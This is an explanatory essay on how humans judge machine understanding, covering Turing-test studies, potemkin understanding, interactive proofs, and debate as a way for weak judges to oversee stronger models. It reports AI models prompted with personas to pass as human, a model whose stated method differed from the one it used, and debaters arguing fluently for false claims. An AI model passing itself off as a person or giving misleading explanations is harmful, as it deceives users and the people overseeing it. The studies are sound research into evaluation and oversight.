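In these games each judge met one partner at a time. In Turing's original game the judge compares two, and Jones and Bergen later tested that version too. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results. The judges were students at the University of California San Diego in one study (126 participants, counting those who played the human) and people recruited online in another (158). Each judge talked with a person and a program on a split screen for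 five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Some models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. A third study, with 205 new participants, extended the conversation to fifteen minutes.

The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human.

| Program | 5 minutes, no persona | 5 minutes, persona | 15 minutes, persona |
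|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – | – |
| ELIZA (takes no instructions) | 23% | – | 17% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. If they couldn't tell it from a person at all, they would have picked it about half the time. Its conversation must therefore have differed from a person's, and the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Reversing every verdict would have made them right in 73 per cent of games.

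Tripling the time may have helped a little against ELIZA, but it made no difference against LLaMa. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but the change of model could explain that as easily as the extra ten minutes. Other studies don't suggest that length matters much either. Readers in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) picked out the human-written group discussion 61 per cent of the time, and its length had no significant effect. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for only two minutes each. They were right in 68 per cent of games overall, and in 60 per cent of games against a program.

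Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave judges much longer in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less written material to train on than English and an everyday spoken form quite different from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 people played against ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Each judge typed questions, read an answer from the model and one from another participant, and gave a verdict after each round and at the end. Seventeen of the final verdicts were right, sixteen were wrong and three were undecided.

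The model passed under the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance, because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who can pick out the person about two-thirds of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* says that the models in Jones and Bergen's test often needed people to tell them how to seem human. In the Finnish test, the model wrote its own instructions after the researchers showed it the game description that the human players received. The researchers added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer.

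### What judges go by

Most judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party test made small talk, asking about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to say "human" if their partner made small spelling mistakes or didn't know something. In the earlier 2023 test, judges based 35 per cent of their decisions mainly on linguistic style and 27 per cent on social and emotional traits.

Segersven and Henttonen checked whether such clues worked. Their judges gave 178 verdicts on individual rounds, with a reason for each. The researchers scored each kind of reason by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. Guessing would produce a score of zero.

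Judges scored −0.35 in the 58 rounds where they went by language. One of them took a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna" as signs of a person. Half the judges began with a clue of this kind. Judges scored 0.14 when they went by signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. They scored highest, at 0.29, when they considered what language models can and can't do, but they did so in only 24 rounds, and the result could be luck.

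Shared experience can help judges. The San Diego students did slightly better than the people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask about their campus. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and the slang right but wasn't convincing about fear or the discipline of training.

Practice with language models themselves may help more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read articles and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. In a first set of sixty articles, the four readers who seldom or never used language models, or never used them for writing, correctly identified 56.7 per cent of the machine-written ones. They also mislabelled about half of the human-written articles, so they were more or less guessing, although their average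 confidence was 4 out of 5.

Five other readers regularly used the models for writing or editing. They identified 92.7 per cent of the machine-written articles and rarely mistook a human-written article for a machine-written one. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had reworded or "humanised" to avoid detection.

Russell and colleagues did not train the five experienced readers or tell them which of their answers were wrong. The five had learnt the signs of machine writing at work. They knew particular words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people made more mistakes.

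Five readers are too few to show how common this skill is. They also had a whole article to study and could not question its author. But Russell and colleagues' result shows that the limits of the human mind don't fully explain the failures in conversation tests. The five readers presumably had no more working memory than the other four, but they knew what to look for.

### Passing for a person

None of these judges had to decide whether the machine understood anything, and passing for a person is poor evidence of understanding. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received a persona, but the persona almost certainly did not double its knowledge of the world. Spelling mistakes and ignorance also help a program pass, so it may have to hide some of its competence.

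People can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. Sociologists have long used similar games to see whether members of one group can pass as members of another. According to Segersven and Henttonen, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty is no reason to conclude that they didn't understand Finnish.

Segersven and Henttonen nevertheless think that critics who dismiss passing the test as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation takes. They have a point: a program that answers a Finn's questions for an hour, on subjects she chooses, can't be reading from a table, for the reasons Levesque gave. ELIZA is a better reason for caution than a lookup table, because it convinced about a fifth of judges with a few tricks. Jones and Bergen could tell that GPT-4.5 had done something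 more impressive only because they had many verdicts to count, and a single judge has only one.

On Diane Proudfoot's reading of Turing, enough such verdicts would be sufficient for intelligence, and GPT-4.5 with its persona seems to come close. But a paragraph of instructions can make the difference, which is awkward for that view. Proudfoot can say that failing the test never proved a lack of intelligence, so the machine might be intelligent without the persona and merely fail to show it. In that case, the interrogators would be wrong about the machine without the persona, and it is less clear why their responses to the version with the persona should settle whether it is intelligent.

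### How anyone judges other people

Defenders of machine understanding reply that people also judge one another by behaviour, since nobody has ever seen anyone else's understanding. If good answers are enough evidence that a neighbour understands Chinese, they should be enough for a computer that answers equally well. Searle heard this argument at Yale and called it the other minds reply.

In 1980, Searle gave only a short paragraph to the objection that we also judge other people's understanding by their behavior. He replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how people detect it in others. If the Chinese room shows that the right program and the right answers can exist without understanding, then understanding can't consist of them. He added that it is no answer to "feign anesthesia", or pretend not to know that minds exist.

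This is a fair answer to someone who thinks understanding is just behaviour, but it doesn't help a judge who accepts that understanding is something more and wants to know who has it. If the Chinese room has shown that a system can give good answers without understanding, she needs a reason to treat her neighbour's good answers as evidence of understanding.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Searle gave two reasons why people find it natural to credit apes and dogs with mental states. One is that people can't otherwise make sense of what the animals do, and the other is that the animals are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. The second reason supports crediting a neighbour with understanding far better than it supports crediting a computer. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce understanding, and the neighbour has a human brain.

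According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of Searle argue that a system needn't be built like a human to understand. If an alien visitor learnt English and discussed its journey sensibly, most people would credit it with understanding before they knew what was inside it. Searle could reply that they would change their minds if they found only a program inside, as he says an observer of his robot would. That reply is consistent, but the judge still can't tell whether a material has the right causal powers for understanding unless it resembles a brain.

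So the judge of a fellow human doesn't infer intrinsic understanding from the answers either. She assumes that other people have it, and uses their answers to find out what they understand. A driving examiner, for example, takes it for granted that the candidate has a mind and checks whether she knows who goes first at a junction.

### Why an exam works

Even that narrower question should be difficult, because a learner could in theory misunderstand an idea in countless ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a short exam can still answer it for people because real learners misunderstand an idea in only a few of those ways.

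English schoolchildren learn that a haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Suppose pupils go wrong in only three ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, some accept any poem of three lines, and some accept any short poem about nature. A teacher can choose, for each mistake, a poem that pupils who make it will judge wrongly. A pupil who judges all three poems correctly must have the correct idea. In general, if there are *k* possible misunderstandings, *k* well-chosen questions are enough to rule them all out.

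Suppose a system might sort poems in any way at all. Twenty poems can be divided into haiku and others in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and only one is correct. After nineteen right answers, the system may still get the twentieth wrong. Moore's experimenter was in the same position with her sealed box until she knew how many states it had.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the elaborate façades of Potemkin villages with nothing behind them, if it gets the whole keystone right but differs from *f*\* somewhere else. A good exam for people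 is therefore a good exam for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

To find out whether they do, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. For their keystone they used a definition, on the grounds that a person who can define a haiku clearly has usually understood what one is. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how each model *used* the concepts that it had defined correctly:

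- Asked whether an example fitted the concept, the models had an error score of 0.55. The researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1, so the models were actually wrong a little over a quarter of the time.
- Asked to produce an example, they failed 40 per cent of the time.
- Asked to edit an example so that it did or did not fit, they also failed 40 per cent of the time.

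In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised the mistake.

The researchers also had models check their own work. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate query, classified it as one or the other. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 per cent. In a further test, each model wrote and answered five new questions related to an exam question it had got right, then graded the answers. Claude, for example, had to work out how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, since they are great-grandchildren of brothers, but then marked the answer wrong. On average, the models' grades contradicted their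 own answers about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because the test misses cases where a model answers wrongly and then marks the answer right.

### How much the potemkins prove

The argument's weak point is the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that anyone who can define a concept correctly must be able to use it. Some students recite explanations they can't use. The researchers recognise part of this problem and tried a stricter keystone that added several examples to the definition. They found that it predicted later success only modestly better. But to count as understanding a concept, a model then had to get ten further examples right. A model that is right nine times out of ten would manage that only about 35 per cent of the time.

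They also argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't find the tasks too hard, and support this with examples of mistakes that such people wouldn't make. Scores from people who had taken the same test would be much better evidence. Some of the tasks look difficult, such as one that required models to spot psychological biases in online forum posts and used expert annotators' opinions as the correct answers.

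The errors are also open to interpretation. A person can know what a rhyme is and still write a bad one. When GPT-4o recognised that its verse didn't rhyme, it gave some evidence that it had the concept but had failed to apply it. Queloz and Beckmann would expect this of a system that uses different mechanisms to explain, write and check. Tomer Ullman's transparent bag of popcorn is another reason to be cautious about treating wrong answers as proof of a missing ability.

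The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The reasoning about exams doesn't depend on the scores, however. Even if every one of these errors has some human counterpart, an examiner still assumes that someone who can define a concept can usually use it. These models used the concepts they had defined much less reliably than she would expect from people who define things correctly 94 per cent of the time. A judge who asked each model only for a definition would often have overestimated its competence.

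The argument also does not apply to some uses of exams. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on others of the same kind. (The next section explains how large such samples must be.) The problem arises when a hospital or a school uses the score to predict how the model will do at something else.

### What the examiner takes for granted

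Many of the judge's limits are the same whether she faces a student or a machine. She can hold about four things in mind, has time for only a few questions, and can't see how the answers were produced. Kripke's sceptic can ask what either the student or the machine means by "plus". Examining the machine's internals has so far helped only a little, and she would get no help from examining the student's brain.

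An examiner knows a great deal about a student before the exam begins. She knows roughly what he could have read in twenty years, so she can think of a question he is unlikely to have seen. She knows that he can't have memorised millions of answers. If he explains a theorem well, she can reasonably expect him to be able to use it. She was once a student herself, and has probably made the same mistakes. Her verdict depends on this knowledge, none of which appears in the exam transcript.

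The judge has no such guide to what a language model has read or which of its abilities go together. She can't find out by imagining herself in the model's place, and doing the same with the man in Searle's Chinese room misled readers about him.

She can learn some of this by experience, as the five readers did, but what she learns may not last. Midway through Russell and colleagues' study, OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1. Four of the five readers coped well with it. The fifth relied heavily on signs of informality. This reader had caught 93 per cent of GPT-4o's articles, even after paraphrasing, but caught only 17 per cent of o1's articles and none of those that the researchers had humanised.

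## A weak questioner and a strong answerer

If a judge can't assume that a system has read what people read or makes the mistakes people make, she would want a test that works whatever the system is like. Computer scientists have found such tests for some mathematical questions, and these let a judge with little computing power check a claim by a far more powerful answerer, even one trying to deceive her.

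### Which network did she scramble?

Two networks of points and lines have the same structure if someone could relabel the points of one so that its lines match the other's. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles don't have the same structure, although each has six points, six lines and two lines at every point. The difference is easy to see with six points, but with thousands the judge may have no practical way to find it, because simple counts like these can match and there are far too many relabellings to try.

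Suppose an answerer with a much faster computer tells her that two large networks differ. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes how she can check, using a procedure he adapts from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson:

1. She tosses a coin to pick one of the networks and keeps the result secret.
2. She relabels the points of that network at random and sends the answerer the scrambled copy.
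3. He tells her which network it came from.
4. She compares his reply with the coin.

If the networks differ in structure, the copy matches only one of them, and he can work out which. If they have the same structure, the copy matches both and doesn't show which one she chose, so he can only guess, however fast his computer is. His chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Another 20 rounds would reduce it to about one in a trillion.

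This is an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover exchanges messages with a verifier, who makes random choices. If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince her. If it is false, any prover has only a small probability of convincing her, which she can calculate and reduce by repeating the exchange. The judge of the networks makes each question from its answer, so she can mark answers to a problem she can't solve.

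Twenty right replies show her that the networks differ, but not where. If she already knew that they differed, perhaps because she built them that way, the same replies would show that the answerer, or someone helping him, can tell these two apart. He might have noticed something deep about them or just tried every relabelling. The test therefore shows competence in a very small domain but doesn't settle whether he understands the networks' structure. A wrong reply would be less informative, since he might have made a mistake even though the networks differ.

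### Shieber's dartboard

Shieber argues that the Turing test works in a similar way, though he offers this as an analogy, not as mathematics. He was answering Block, who held that a system might perform well without a general capacity to reply sensibly, and that even this capacity might come from a lookup table. Shieber thinks fairly short conversations can rule out both possibilities, with a tiny chance of error.

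To explain how a judge could test for a general capacity, Shieber imagines throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, a judge can draw possible conversations at random and count how many the machine handles sensibly. Shieber supposes that a machine has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and that it passes if it does so in at least three-quarters of the sample. With *k* conversations, the chance that a machine without the capacity passes is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The actual chance is lower, since even a machine that replied sensibly exactly half the time would pass a test of 100 conversations only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

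To rule out memorising, Shieber needs a limit on storage. He supposes that matter could hold one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect space to fluctuate. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of at most about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.

English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of things a questioner might plausibly have typed. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more possibilities than the universe could store. Speaking 140 words at an ordinary pace takes less than a minute. Even if Shieber had underestimated the universe's storage capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words would be enough to exceed it.

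His figure is probably much too high. According to more recent physics, a region's surface area, not its volume, limits how much information it can hold, which lowers the total to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber adds that this limit holds however finely matter divides, so it also rules out Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might hold the table.

The argument relies on Shieber's formula, which requires the judge to choose conversations independently, with every possible one equally likely. A real judge can't easily do that. If she keeps to familiar subjects, a table of stock replies might pass. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts her questions to earlier replies could in theory do much better than random sampling, but that depends on her skill.

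She must also recognise a sensible reply, whereas the judge of the networks only had to look at her coin. The machine must have no outside help, unlike Shieber's six-line program, which passes messages between two judges just as Block's Jones passed moves between two grandmasters.

An interactive proof convinces only the person who conducts it. Anyone could write out twenty coin tosses and twenty matching replies without knowing anything about networks. Shieber thinks the same is true of conversations with machines, and gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the questioner asks only what she knows the program can handle. The transcript looks excellent to an outsider but is no evidence of a general capacity. So a reader of a published chatbot conversation has much weaker evidence than the person who chose the questions, unless the reader has good reason to trust how that person chose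 them.

Shieber claims only that Block's objection fails. He leaves open whether another objection might succeed, and he doesn't claim to have shown that a machine which passes is intelligent. The judge can therefore conclude at most that the machine is competent and hasn't memorised its replies.

### Good answers without ridiculous ones

Shieber's standard allows a machine to talk nonsense in half of all conversations, and he accepts that some people would want a stricter one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, set a high pass mark and add a separate limit on very bad answers. They start from a *scope*, which is a set of questions together with the probability of asking each one. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and they call an answer ridiculous if it scores 0. A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

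- Its average score is at least a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is no higher than a very low limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

The score a system gets for answering "I don't know" depends on the question. That answer might be ridiculous for 1 + 1, but it is excellent for a famous unsolved problem.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer this as a definition of understanding, not only a test for it. They follow the pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that a concept consists of its practical effects, and they think looking inside a system adds nothing to what its answers show. Their definition is therefore a version of the competence sense, and neither Searle nor Queloz and Beckmann would accept it as complete. Still, the second condition covers something an average leaves out. A doctor who gives excellent advice to 999 patients and tells the thousandth to drink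 bleach has a very high average, but few people would say she understands medicine.

A judge can estimate the average from fairly few questions. If a system scores 0.9 on 1,000 random questions, she can be 95 per cent confident that its true average is above 0.875. This works for a scope of any size, even an infinite one, as long as she draws the questions independently and with the right probabilities.

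Rare failures are much harder to exclude. Suppose she asks 3,000 random questions and gets no ridiculous answers. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. In general, after *n* questions without a failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could pass her test and still give a thousand ridiculous answers daily. If a system failed on only one secret input, finding that input would be as hard as finding the sequence that opens the combination lock.

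Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend asking about 10,000 questions to judge how often a system gives ridiculous answers. People often have to mark the answers, which at $10 each would cost $100,000 every time the developers retrain the system. If even three of the 10,000 answers were ridiculous, the judge could not confirm that the system stays within the limit of about 1 in 2,000 that Leyton-Brown and Shoham use as an example.

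They concluded in 2024 that language models didn't understand any non-trivial domain, because the models sometimes gave ridiculous answers. That conclusion was about the models of the time, but the arithmetic applies to any system.

### An explanation for a thousand questions

Teachers ask a few questions rather than 10,000, and add "explain your answer". Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who write that "an explanation is worth a thousand questions", give a precise account of why this helps. If a pupil works out 23 × 47 and describes a correct general method of multiplication, the teacher learns how the pupil would answer countless other multiplication questions.

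An explanation here means an unambiguous procedure, such as a computer program, an equation or a table that the system consults. Levesque's pamphlet on addition would qualify, and it covers all 10²⁰⁰ lists of numbers. Suppose a scope is half multiplication and half literature, and the system supplies a correct procedure for multiplying. The judge can then ask only about literature, and she learns as much from each question as she would from two to four questions drawn from the original mixture.

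This shortcut requires assuming that the system really used the procedure it gave and that it would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state both assumptions explicitly. The first assumption was false for the language model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. The second is false for people who know how to carry but sometimes forget.

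They also warn that a string of convincing words is not enough, and give an example from a November 2023 conversation with ChatGPT. Event B happened during event A, while C started after A did and ended before B did. This information doesn't settle whether B or C started first. ChatGPT answered that B did, explaining that C must have started later because it ended before B. When reminded that events have duration, it gave the opposite order with an equally fluent explanation.

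A program is safer, because the judge can run it on new questions herself. But she then learns only that the program works, not whether the system would have followed it.

### Right for the wrong reason

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether a model's explanations were accompanied by effective action. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to improve software over ten rounds. In each round it received measurements, gave a diagnosis, chose a change and received the result. Chacón Sartori counted how often the change helped and how often the measurements moved as the explanation implied.

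In one task the model tried to make ten test programs run faster by choosing settings for a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor. Its changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but only 41 per cent of its explanations proved correct. For one program, it proposed a change that it expected to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast nearby memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed.

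The other task was to adjust the training of a small neural network that classified pictures. Ninety per cent of the explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 per cent of the changes helped. In one round the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, then chose a remedy that left the network with a 52 per cent higher error score.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on what the model can observe. In the compiler task, it had only indirect signs of what the processor was doing, so it relied on rules of thumb that often worked for reasons it misidentified. In the training task, it could see the problem directly but not how to fix it. He admits that the tasks differed in other ways, including the number of possible changes (12 and 24). His method of judging explanations is also rough, since a measurement can coincidentally change as predicted, or fail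 to change even though the explanation is right.

He concludes that to understand, a system must have a coherent explanation that fits the facts, and must act *because of* that explanation. This is a reasonable demand, but his success rates don't show whether the model met it. A mechanic can act on a correct diagnosis and still choose the wrong repair. To find out whether an explanation guides the action, a researcher would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changes too.

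The compiler result is more worrying for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's judge. If she had credited the model with every case its explanations seemed to cover, she would have been wrong about the reasons more often than right, and would therefore have had little idea where the model would start to fail. But she could have caught the mistake about cache misses without knowing much about processors, just by asking what the explanation predicted and then reading the counter.

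### Two strong systems and a weak judge

A judge often has no simple measurement to check a system's answers against. On advanced science, for example, she may not know which answers are right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed debate as a way to help her. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

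*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns of up to 100 words each. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement before and after reading a debate. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

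| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard a single adviser argue for one statement didn't improve (51.3 per cent accuracy before and 48.8 per cent after). So debate helped people, but they still chose the false statement more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3 per cent, and letting them talk it over first didn't raise it further.

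In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a judge can check more for itself. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic (a second copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a setup in which the proposer argued alone. To score the judges, they averaged accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

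The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic, taking the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A second round of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

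The rule would make sense, though. A critic who thinks a program is faulty can name an input on which it fails, and checking that input takes little skill even though finding it may take a lot. In the same way, the judge of the networks could mark answers she couldn't have worked out. But the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment mostly had only the arguments to go on, and in every debate they read, one copy of Claude argued fluently for something false.
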